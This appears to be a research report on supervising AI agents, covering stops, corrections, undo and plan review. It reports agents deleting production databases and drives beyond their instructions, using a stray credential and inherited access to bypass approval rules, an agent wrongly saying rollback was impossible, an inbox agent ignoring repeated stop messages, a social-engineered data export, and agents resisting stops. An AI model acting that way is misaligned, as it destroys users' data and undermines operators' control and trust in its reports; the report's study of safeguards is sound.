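| Failed intervention or handoff | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
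| Behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Delegated authority spreads | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

"No timely intervention" means that the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect. It appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others, by far the most lopsided result in that direction. The timing condition would lead us to expect this gap, but it is also partly a matter of definition, because a person who takes part in every contribution nearly always has a chance to step in. In the few low-autonomy cases, the system usually published its output immediately, as when Apple's news summaries announced the winner of a darts championship before the final.

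These are counts of public reports, not failure rates, and journalists are more likely to write about a deleted database than about an agent that someone stopped in time. Most of the high-autonomy incidents come from the later part of a ten-year period, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. Neither collection records how many actions the agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone could have undone the result, so nobody can tell from them how long correction windows usually are.

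### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday, 24 April 2026, it lost its production database, the one its customers were using. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It had a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent found a token in an unrelated file, a digital key that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses but that also gave it authority to delete production data. It sent Railway a single command, and nine seconds later the database was gone, along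 with the backups in the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's account of its own reasons may be just a plausible story. If this account is right, the agent made a route error when it tried to solve a login problem by deleting a volume, and an execution error when it deleted the wrong one.

Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But even someone watching the screen would have had nine seconds to read the command, see what was wrong and stop it. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so they would have had to look it up to see the mistake.

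Railway's customers could also delete a volume from its dashboard, and then had 48 hours to change their minds. Deletions through the API, the interface through which programs send commands, had practically no correction window. Ten minutes would have been ample time to reverse a dashboard deletion. According to Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026), deletions through the API can now also be undone for 48 hours.

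Crane restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported in the company's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of a disaster, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. But the recovery came too late to prevent the disruption on Saturday.

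### Limits and prohibitions

An operator who can't react in nine seconds can try to make it impossible for the agent to do the damage. A hard limit, such as a token that works only in staging, doesn't depend on anyone noticing the mistake. A prohibition in the agent's instructions is much easier to write, but it works only if the agent obeys it.

The PocketOS agent's instructions prohibited it from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and the agent quoted this rule afterwards. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

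In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but it deleted the production database (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and names the agent's direct access to production data as the biggest problem.

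The word "freeze" may have made this worse, since it sounds like a setting that locks something. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the same conversation as all his others. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, so a goal that seems more pressing can override it. We can't tell from these incidents how often typed rules fail, because the cases where an agent follows a rule don't make the news. But the incidents do show that a rule can fail when it matters most, so an operator who won't be watching can't rely on one.

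Replit now prevents its agent from modifying the production database and lets it read only a copy, according to Replit's *Development and production*. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and publishing the application applies those changes to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. A user who approves without understanding the warning can still lose a column of customer data, but the agent can no longer delete one on its own in the middle of a task.

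Limits fail when the agent holds a credential that its operator didn't know about or didn't mean to give it. Crane complained that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but that Railway hadn't made it obvious which to choose. On either account, PocketOS didn't know what its token could do. A sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and programs an agent can reach, would probably have prevented the deletion if it had blocked access to the file containing the token.

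In December 2025, changes to Amazon's production systems required approval from two people. An engineer assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. Amazon had written the approval rule for people, and the system that enforced it treated the agent as the engineer, which let Kiro bypass the rule. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

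A spending cap has a different weakness because it limits only the amount. A prepaid card with $20 on it would have stopped the journalist's agent from buying a dozen eggs for $31.43, but one with $50 would have let the purchase through, although he hadn't wanted the agent to buy anything.

Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents to Railway through a dedicated server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. This limits an agent to what the tools offer, but Abdelwahab's claim that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

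Often the task requires the same permission that makes the error possible. The user who lost 15 years of family photographs had asked an agent to clean up a desktop, so the agent needed permission to remove files. A rule protecting the photo folder would have prevented the loss, but only if the user had thought of it. The operator needs a way to reverse errors that nobody foresees.

### What undo requires

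*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full. The person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. No one outside can have seen, received or acted on the change.

A deletion in November 2025 failed the first condition. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, identified as Tassos M, was using Google's coding agent Antigravity to build a program that would sort his pictures by rating. The agent tried to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026), it ran a command that targeted the whole D: drive instead, deleting everything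 without asking and bypassing the recycle bin. Tassos had turned on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without waiting for the user.

He couldn't recover the deleted files, but he had copied most of them to another drive, which the agent's command didn't affect. Crane, however, couldn't use PocketOS's volume backups, because they were stored in the same place as the data and disappeared from his view with it.

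Both operators lost a protection they would have had if they had deleted the data by hand. Windows normally puts files that a person deletes into the recycle bin, and Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion. Designers had built undo into the screens that people click on, but the agents sent their commands by another route. To know whether an agent's action is reversible, an operator has to find out which route the agent will use.

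PocketOS's case did not meet the second condition. A copy of the data existed, but only Railway could reach it, and more than 30 hours after the deletion the company still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Lemkin could restore his data himself, but the agent told him this wouldn't work. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's instructions for new users described a rollback that covered database changes, but Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. He tried the rollback anyway and got the data back. An operator who kept believing the agent could have left the database deleted even though it was recoverable.

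### Undo and later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when other people keep working after an agent's mistake. They changed a text file as an agent would, made a later edit as a colleague would, and then tried three ways of undoing the first change:

| Way of undoing | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file from a saved copy | Colleague's work lost | Colleague's work lost |
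| Restore it only if nobody has changed it since | No undo; colleague's work kept | No undo; colleague's work kept |
| Compare the original, the agent's version and the current one, and merge them | Agent's change removed; colleague's work kept | No undo; colleague's work kept |

All four test files gave the same results, and databases behaved similarly. When the researchers deleted a table to undo its creation, they also deleted a row that someone had added in the meantime. The database then looked just as it had before the agent touched it, so a check against the starting state would have reported a perfect recovery.

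Programmers use Git to record versions of their code. The usual way to undo the latest commit (a saved set of changes) is to step back by one. If an operator does this to undo an agent's commit after a colleague has committed something else, it removes the colleague's commit from the history instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file may survive on disk.

A mistake in a shared file rarely becomes uncorrectable at a single moment. Suppose an agent damages a document at nine o'clock and four people keep working in it. Restoring the old copy at 9:05 erases a few minutes of their work, while restoring it at noon erases the whole morning's. Even an operator with good backups benefits from noticing the mistake early, before restoring the old copy would erase too much work to be worthwhile.

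The outcome can also depend on small technical details. The researchers closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor did not come back in any of them. They tested each browser with a different method, so the browser may not explain the whole difference. Still, a simple list of reversible actions could not include "close a tab" without conditions.

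They have nevertheless made such a list, of 536 tools that agents can call. It is a rough draft, which they prepared with help from AI:

| Class | What it means | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The tool changes nothing | 333 |
| Restorable | The agent can put things back exactly | 31 |
| Compensable | A further step gives an acceptable result at a known cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
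| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half are in the last class. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's suggestions, he agreed with 75 of the 148 labels he rated, put 67 in a more serious class and put six in a milder one. Some of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might see a change before anyone reversed it. The draft is too uncertain to settle how any single tool should be classified, but it gives little support to the idea that most of what agents do can simply be undone.

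### Rollback systems for agents

Few research systems for agents offer rollback, a return to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over time, found it in 27 of 435 works. That count covers three operations: correcting something the agent has stored, reversing a partly finished series of steps, and, most rarely, undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment.

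Several systems from 2026 try to do more. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime, the software through which an agent acts, that saves the agent's files and running programs at chosen moments. The runtime can't copy a remote service, so it records how to reverse each change there. For instance, before the agent alters a row in a remote database, the runtime saves the old values. To roll back, it restores the local copy and reverses the recorded changes on the remote service.

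Restoring local files and remote services together avoids a common problem. Suppose an agent corrects some customer records and writes a report of what it changed. A system that restores only local files removes the report, leaving the operator with altered records and no account of the changes. Guo and colleagues found that their method added only 1–3% to the time that administration tasks took, so speed is a weak reason to do without it. The method works only for remote services that it supports and that offer some way to reverse a change.

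After a rollback, the agent's record of the conversation may still include actions whose effects no longer exist. If the system erases that record too, the agent may make the same mistake again. Planarian gives the agent a description of the state it has returned to and what happened last time, and *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its surroundings but keeps a memory of earlier attempts. This information helps when an approach visibly failed. If the agent misread the goal, however, the earlier attempt may look like a success in that memory, and the operator still has to explain what was wrong with it.

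Other systems delay an action's effects so that there is less to undo. *Cordon* (2026) describes a runtime that collects the effects of an agent's tool calls and checks them as a group before releasing them. Railway's dashboard similarly lets people review a batch of changes and discard some before any take effect. STRATUS, which *POLAR* (2026) summarises, divides repairs to a computer system into limited batches. A separate agent lists the actions in each batch and reverses them if a measure of severity triggers a reversal.

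Reviewing a whole batch of staged actions can reveal problems that no single step does, such as an agent reading a confidential file and then preparing an email to a stranger. But staging is awkward when the next step depends on a real response. An agent can't plan a trip around a hotel's confirmation while the system is still holding the booking request.

The harm caused by a delay also depends on the action. A company can usually wait 48 hours for a database to disappear, though this uses some storage. The same delay would be absurd for an answer to a customer standing at a rental desk, and it would ruin the nurse's blood samples. Abdelwahab's advice to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast" works best when the destructive and recoverable actions are separate.

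### When the effect reaches someone else

Snapshots and reversing steps are least effective once another person has seen or felt the result. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. That member had no connection to the agent or its user and no way to stop either.

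In one case, someone disguised a request as routine administration and got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. The firm's system logged the export only after the data had left. Even if the firm restored every file on its own computers, someone else would still have the records. Waghmare and Sufi class intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even when the sender can delete the message, because deleting it doesn't make anyone forget what it said.

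For effects like these, the operator needs to intervene before release. Holding a message for ten minutes gives the operator a chance to stop it, but even a perfect copy of the outbox doesn't help stop a message that has already gone. Preventing the agent from sending anything outside the company would also work, if the task allows it.

Operators can still repair some of the harm afterwards. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines recovery as moving from a harmful state to a safe one in which someone has mitigated or remedied the harm "wherever possible", which is a lower standard than restoring the original state. The office worker can send a customer a corrected invoice and an apology, which will usually be enough. If the customer has already paid the wrong amount, the worker also has to arrange a refund. If the invoice revealed another customer's prices, a corrected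 version won't undo the disclosure.

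## Whether a stop or a correction takes effect

An operator who notices a mistake in time still has to get the robot or agent to act on the stop or correction. A stop may halt only part of the work, and a correction may change the wrong thing even if it arrives promptly.

### Five ways to intervene

Suppose an office worker's agent is sending the month's invoices. It has sent 12, is writing the 13th and has 27 more queued. It marks each invoice as sent in the accounts just before sending it, and it has asked a second agent to look up customers' discounts. The worker then sees that the invoices use last year's prices.

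She could pause the agent, so that it keeps its goal and can resume later, or stop it, which ends the task. She could redirect it by telling it to use this year's prices and carry on. She could revoke some of its authority, such as its permission to send mail. Or she could replace the goal by telling it to forget the invoices and write an apology to the 12 customers.

| Intervention | The invoice under way | The 27 in the queue | The second agent | The accounts |
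|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Waits, or goes out first | Wait | Carries on unless the pause reaches it | May show an invoice as sent that is still waiting |
| Stop | Breaks off, if the step allows it | Never go out | Carries on unless the stop reaches it | Stay wrong until someone repairs them |
| Redirect | Often goes out at the old price | Go out at the new prices, if the agent revises them | Keeps its old instructions until the agent updates them | The agent has to correct them |
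| Revoke permission to send | Can't go out | Fail one by one | Carries on, since it sends no mail | May show invoices as sent that never went |
| Replace the goal | The agent drops it, or finishes it first | May still go out unless someone cancels them | Carries on with work nobody needs | The new goal gives the agent no reason to repair them |

A paused agent has halted safely if it can resume without skipping an invoice or sending one twice. After a stop, nothing more should happen without a new command, the accounts should match what went out, and the worker should have a list of both. A redirected agent doesn't have to halt, but it needs a clean point to switch, or the 13th invoice may mix old and new prices. Revoking permission prevents one kind of further harm but can also leave the agent unable to clean up, so a person has to be able to do it instead. If the worker replaces the goal,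 the old task should be properly stopped before the new one begins.

The quickest way to stop a robot isn't always the safest. A courier robot told to stop in the middle of a service road should finish crossing first, and a robot arm holding a glass should keep its grip.

Sometimes the equipment doesn't allow a halt. In software for small laboratory motors, tl-elliptec's *The stop() command* describes an urgent command that skips ahead of other queued commands. It stops a motor that is moving continuously, but a motor travelling to a set position still completes its move.

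### Three messages to an inbox agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. She ran it on a Mac mini and could message it from her phone. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. She then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* quotes her condition: "don't action until I tell you to".

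The real inbox was much bigger. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and when the emails filled that space, OpenClaw condensed the earlier part of the conversation. This step, called compaction, seems to have dropped her condition. The agent said it would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep.

Yue told the OpenClaw agent "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", according to screenshots quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*. The agent kept deleting emails. She ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" (Krebs on Security, 2026) and ended the processes there. Wang and colleagues say that the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by then. The emails may have been recoverable for a while, however, since the agent wrote about trashing them and Gmail normally keeps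 trashed mail for 30 days.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to move from a toy inbox to a real one with the same safeguards (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). But she supervised well, because she noticed the error while most of the harm was still preventable and knew what she wanted to change.

Readers told her afterwards that a plain "stop" was hard-coded into OpenClaw. If so, the program would have intercepted that word and ended the run itself, whereas her longer messages went to the model as further instructions. The chat box on her phone didn't show whether a message would go to the program or the model.

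The developers' response fits this explanation. A release from the same month (OpenClaw, 2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run, and made the program accept exclamation marks after them. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of her messages would now work.

A longer list doesn't remove the problem. The program matches only whole messages, so "stop deleting my email" would probably still go to the model. Looser matching would end the run even when someone mentioned a bus stop. "Do not do that" is also ambiguous, since the user may want to cancel one step and keep the rest. Ending the whole run is probably the better choice, because having to start again is usually less harmful than losing an inbox. A button marked "Stop" avoids this ambiguity.

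Other operators have had to go outside the system they were using. Wang and colleagues describe a German man whose Amazon Alexa started playing music at full volume at 2 a.m. while he was away. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and it stopped only when the police entered his flat and unplugged it. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept mistakenly sending technicians while staff tried to stop it. In most of the cases where people regained control, they did so through a second device, an administrator or some other outside route.

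A stop therefore needs its own channel, which bypasses the model and works from wherever the operator gives instructions. If Yue could start the deletion from her phone, she should have been able to stop it from there. The channel should also report whether the work has stopped. Researchers have found that agents sometimes resist being stopped before they finish a task, which is another reason not to route the stop through the model.

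### How far a stop reaches

OpenClaw's developers now treat stopping current work and redirecting future work as separate operations. By default, a message that arrives during a run redirects it. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that the message doesn't interrupt a tool that is already running. If the agent has asked for several actions in sequence, the current one finishes, the program skips the rest, and the model then receives the message. If the agent has asked for several in parallel, they all run before the model receives it, so if a user writes "wrong folder" during a parallel batch of ten deletions, all ten deletions still run.

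The program can show a message as sent before the model has read it. A typed request to stop sent this way "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". Users can now interrupt some running tools so that a correction reaches the model sooner, without ending the run. With some models, they can also correct the work before the model finishes its response, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026). Tools that can't be interrupted still have to finish before the model sees the correction.

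Delegation makes stopping harder, because the agent that receives the command may no longer be doing most of the work. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, stopping a main run also cancels the sub-agents it started and any that those sub-agents started. Queued sub-agents never begin, and completed results remain available. But commands that an agent deliberately started in the background keep running. The recommended way to end them is to ask the agent, so the user has to complete the stop by giving another instruction.

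The stop command reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. This matters because an operator who thinks everything has halted will probably stop checking for sub-agents that are still running.

Revoking an operator's access can stop more work than sending a message, because OpenClaw also stops the sub-agents that depend on that access. Sub-agents interrupted by a restart can resume afterward, but only if OpenClaw can confirm that the original operator still has authority. Sub-agents that a person explicitly stopped do not resume, since otherwise a restart could revive work that someone had deliberately ended.

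In a shared conversation, OpenClaw by default lets one person redirect a run that another started, and the run keeps the permissions of the person who started it. Someone who isn't allowed to delete a file may therefore be able to have it deleted by redirecting a colleague's run. An organisation can turn this off, but then someone who spots a mistake in a colleague's run can't correct the run with an ordinary message.

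### The legal duty to provide a stop

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Among other things, the people responsible for oversight must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it halt "in a safe state". The duty applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

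This duty was due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. Amendments in 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. No provider is under this duty yet.

An agent that tidies a private inbox would generally fall outside the high-risk categories even then. For high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't define "safe state" or mention queued work or sub-agents. A button that stopped the main agent but left three others running would be hard to defend as a safe halt, but the wording doesn't specify everything the button has to stop. Providers will have to decide that for each system, probably with help from technical standards.

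### Correcting a waypoint and correcting a goal

If a nurse moves one waypoint in a courier robot's list, she changes only the legs on either side of it. She can see the new route before the robot drives it, and she doesn't have to explain why she moved the point.

Suppose instead that she has told the robot to take blood samples to the laboratory, and it is about to enter the isolation ward. She says "not through there," and the robot has to work out what "there" covers. Say the route through the ward's main door takes four minutes, the route through its side door takes five, and the covered walkway outside takes seven (all the numbers are invented). If the robot marks only the main door as blocked, the quickest remaining route is through the side door into the same ward, so it repeats the error while obeying her words.

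The robot could also overgeneralise. If it concludes that all wards are off limits, it will take the walkway today, as she wanted, but refuse to deliver to the children's ward tomorrow. She may not connect the refusal with what she said the day before.

It could also plan around the correction. If its planner treats her interruptions only as delays, the fastest plan may be to use the ward when she isn't watching. A planner that minimises time and has a model of when delays occur could arrive at this plan without any wish to deceive her. The PocketOS agent worked around a technical obstacle in a similar way when its login failed and it used another token.

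The nurse can reduce the ambiguity by giving her reason. Saying "Patients in there catch infections easily" rules out the side door but still allows the children's ward, unless its patients are also at risk. But a reason takes longer to say than "stop", and the robot is already at the door, so she would do better to pause the robot first and explain afterwards.

### What the moment of a correction reveals

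A robot can also try to infer the reason for a correction from the correction itself. Researchers have mostly treated a physical correction either as a demonstration of the right motion or as evidence that the person prefers the new motion to the old one. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether when a person steps in provides additional information.

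The study used 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who had each supervised a robot arm putting shapes into matching coloured holes. The researchers deliberately gave the arm some wrong targets. People could grab the gripper and guide it at any time. When they let go, the robot planned a new path to the closest suitable hole, so someone who pulled the arm away from a wrong hole but released it too soon could send it to another wrong one.

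The researchers trained one model to estimate how likely a person with a given goal *g* would be to step in at time *t*, judging by the arm's motion up to then. Another model used where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it, together written *s*. They then combined the two:

$$P(g \mid t, s) \propto P(t \mid g)^{0.8}\, P(s \mid g)^{0.2}$$

Suppose the first movement slightly favours the blue hole over the red one, by 0.6 to 0.4. But the person stepped in just as the arm turned away from the red hole, and the timing model gives 0.3 for someone who wanted red and 0.1 for someone who wanted blue. The combined estimate is then about 69% for red. (These probabilities are invented, but the weights are those of the study.)

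For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the arm's path, the combined model estimated the goal better than either model alone. When the researchers included the latest corrections, it did worse than the model that ignored timing. Timing also did not improve the estimate once the person had finished the correction, because people usually let go very close to the right hole.

The method helps most with early corrections, which limits its practical value because many people waited until the robot arm had almost arrived. The earliest corrections were the least common, making up only 6.5% of the data, and the researchers didn't analyse them separately because there were so few. Still, when someone does step in early, the robot could begin moving toward the right goal before they have finished guiding it.

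The timing of a correction can also be a misleading sign of how serious the error is. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, the researchers found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. A robot that treated every early correction as a sign of a serious error would therefore draw the wrong conclusions. The new models also ran only on recordings, so nobody has yet seen how people react to a robot that acts on the models' guesses.

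### When users change their minds

Software agents receive most of their corrections as text. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents use these corrections in 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map, a forum and a site for sharing code. For each task, a language model rewrote the request to be incomplete, contain a mistake or include an extra requirement, and wrote a message correcting it. The agent started on the faulty request and received the message 60% of the way through the steps it would otherwise have taken. It succeeded if its final result matched the corrected request.

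| Model | Message added a detail | Message corrected a mistake | Message dropped a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without the message | 13% | 2% | 30% |

The last row shows that the messages made a large difference, most clearly for corrected mistakes, where an agent that ignored the message almost always failed. But the experiment has no run in which the agent received the right request from the start. Some of the tasks that Opus failed may have been too hard for it even without an interruption, so the table can't show how much worse an agent does when it is interrupted. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

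Most agents that recovered did so within about ten actions of the message, and success rates hardly rose after that. A user who sees no result ten or fifteen actions after sending a correction might reasonably stop the agent and start again.

Several corrections were harder to follow than one. Opus succeeded in 42% of the tasks when the user corrected three faults in the original request in three separate messages. Messages could also hurt performance. Mistral Large 3 solved 21 tasks when it wasn't told that it could drop a requirement, but failed 10 of those when it was told. Some of those failures could be chance, since an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

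The best time to interrupt depended on the model. In another comparison, Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. Sonnet's success rate fell from 47% to 42%. Opus may have been better at keeping the useful part of its earlier work. The test didn't count any harm the agent did before the message arrived, so these figures don't show that a user of Opus should delay a correction.

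Interruptions can also go wrong while a model is still reasoning, before it acts. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics and programming problems and interrupted their reasoning at set points. Changing the problem late in the reasoning cut performance by up to 60%. When the researchers changed it 30% of the way through, about 80% of the resulting errors came from what they call self-doubt, in which the model fails to check the new information and use it in its answer.

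The researchers also tried to end the reasoning by inserting the marker that closes it. Some models carried on reasoning in the answer instead, which made the answer up to ten times as long. When only asked to hurry, some models stopped reasoning and immediately gave a wrong answer. Adding a short piece of guidance to the update removed the loss that updates caused on the easier mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder ones. The main tests used fairly small models with public weights, so the figures may not hold for the best agents.

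An agent can acknowledge a correction without applying it to work it has already done. In one map task that Zou and colleagues describe, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent had already entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point when the user asked it to start from Randyland, an art museum across the river. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" box and reported the time difference for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the box and recalculated both routes. A user could have told the two runs apart by looking at that box, but not from the agent's acknowledgement.

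## Reviewing the plan before work starts

*The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant* reprints the order Grant sent William Sherman in April 1864. The order describes some other forces' movements in detail, including where two columns in western Virginia would start and where the cavalry of one would turn east to join the other. Grant gave Sherman only a goal, but he asked to see Sherman's plan early. The US Army now treats the order and the plan together as models of mission command.

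Sherman still chose his method, but once Grant had the plan, he could object before anyone marched and compare later reports with it. A robot or software agent can give its operator the same opportunity by turning the goal into steps that the operator can edit or reject. The operator can then compare what the agent does with the approved steps, much as they would with waypoints.

When a courier robot plans its own path to the wrong laboratory, the mistake doesn't show up as a deviation from that path. If the nurse reads the plan before the robot leaves, she may notice that it ends at the teaching laboratory (an interpretation error) or goes through the isolation ward (a route error). An arrival time of ten past six might also remind her that the analysts go home at six, exposing a specification error that a list of positions wouldn't. Reviewing the plan does little to catch execution errors,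 such as clipping a door frame, because they aren't part of the plan.

Reading a route still takes less thought than choosing one. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. The nurse could partly guard against this by deciding what she would refuse before she opens the plan.

### What to put in a plan

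Suppose an office worker asks an agent to bill the month's 40 customers, and it proposes to "collect the billing data, prepare the invoices and send them." She has no reason to object, because this is her own request in more words. A more useful plan might include these lines (the details are invented):

| Line in the plan | What she can notice |
|---|---|
| Take prices from the list in the sales folder, last changed 14 months ago | The prices went up in January |
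| Apply no discounts, because the customer records show none | A colleague keeps the discounts in a separate file |
| Send by email; the customer portal would also work but takes a day longer | Two customers accept invoices only through the portal |
| Send all 40 together; nobody can recall them after ten minutes | She would rather see one invoice first |
| Finish when the invoices match the accounts | They could match and both be wrong |
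| Stop and ask if a total differs from last month's by more than 20% | A price rise of 5% wouldn't set this off |

The right level of detail is hard to find. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. One imagined asking for a program that travels from X to Y and stops at T for a break. An agent might just add T to the list of places, when the program needed a new setting for the length of the stop. A plan with the line "stop at T" would fit both readings, so the developer could approve it without noticing that the agent had read the request differently. Other developers ended up explaining things that any colleague would take for granted.

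Detail in a plan is most useful where two reasonable readings of the request would lead to different actions. If every step is detailed, people stop reading. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that presents its plan as an editable list of steps in plain language and starts work only when the user accepts the plan. Five of the 12 people who tried it found the plans wordy or complained that one step contained several ideas.

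Stating assumptions in the plan helps for the same reason. One of those 12 participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and the agent looked up prices assuming that the user didn't live in Washington state. The participant corrected this during the work, but could have caught it before the search began if the plan had stated it.

The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) involved agents in writing the plan partly to bring out such assumptions. They also listed what the work should not include, and had several agents work on a plan so that disagreements would reveal gaps. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed instead gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers. But two models can share the same wrong assumption, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A disagreement at least identifies a choice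 that someone has to make.

Listing alternatives in a plan shows the operator choices that would otherwise be hidden. Marking irreversible steps shows the operator which ones to check most carefully, though a designer can't always assign the marks in advance. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible and scrolling never is, but clicking a button is "maybe" because it could open a menu or place an order. The software applies these labels as each action comes up. A step in a plan can often be clearer than a label on a click, since "place the order" is irreversible whichever button does it.

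With a success test, both the agent and the operator can see when a plan has failed. Mozannar and colleagues ran their agent on a set of web games in which a password appears when the player succeeds. The agent made a new plan in 52.9% of the games, about as often as it failed. Their other tests had no such signal, so the agent had to decide for itself when it was done.

### Two drives on Mars

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reviewed routes from a generative model under unusually good conditions. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover from Earth or stop it in time. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that for 28 years, human drivers had drawn routes as waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent them for the rover to follow. For two Perseverance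 drives, Anthropic's model Claude proposed the waypoints from orbital images and ground-slope data. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

Before sending the commands, JPL ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The engineers also reviewed the routes and made minor changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not used showed more clearly that rippled sand lay on both sides of a tight passage, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. They had reason to be careful, since an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

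NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* describes how human drivers planned the opening stretch of the second drive from the rover's own photographs of the ground ahead. They didn't have to approve every turn after that. The rover's self-driving software could steer around obstacles between waypoints, but only inside marked "keep-in zones".

The reviewers had a plan in coordinates, a simulator to try it on, and photographs the planner lacked. The office worker reading about invoices may have none of these, though she knows something about her customers. It was also fairly clear what the Mars engineers wanted. A simulation can predict where the rover will end up and which hazards it will meet, but not whether the place is worth visiting.

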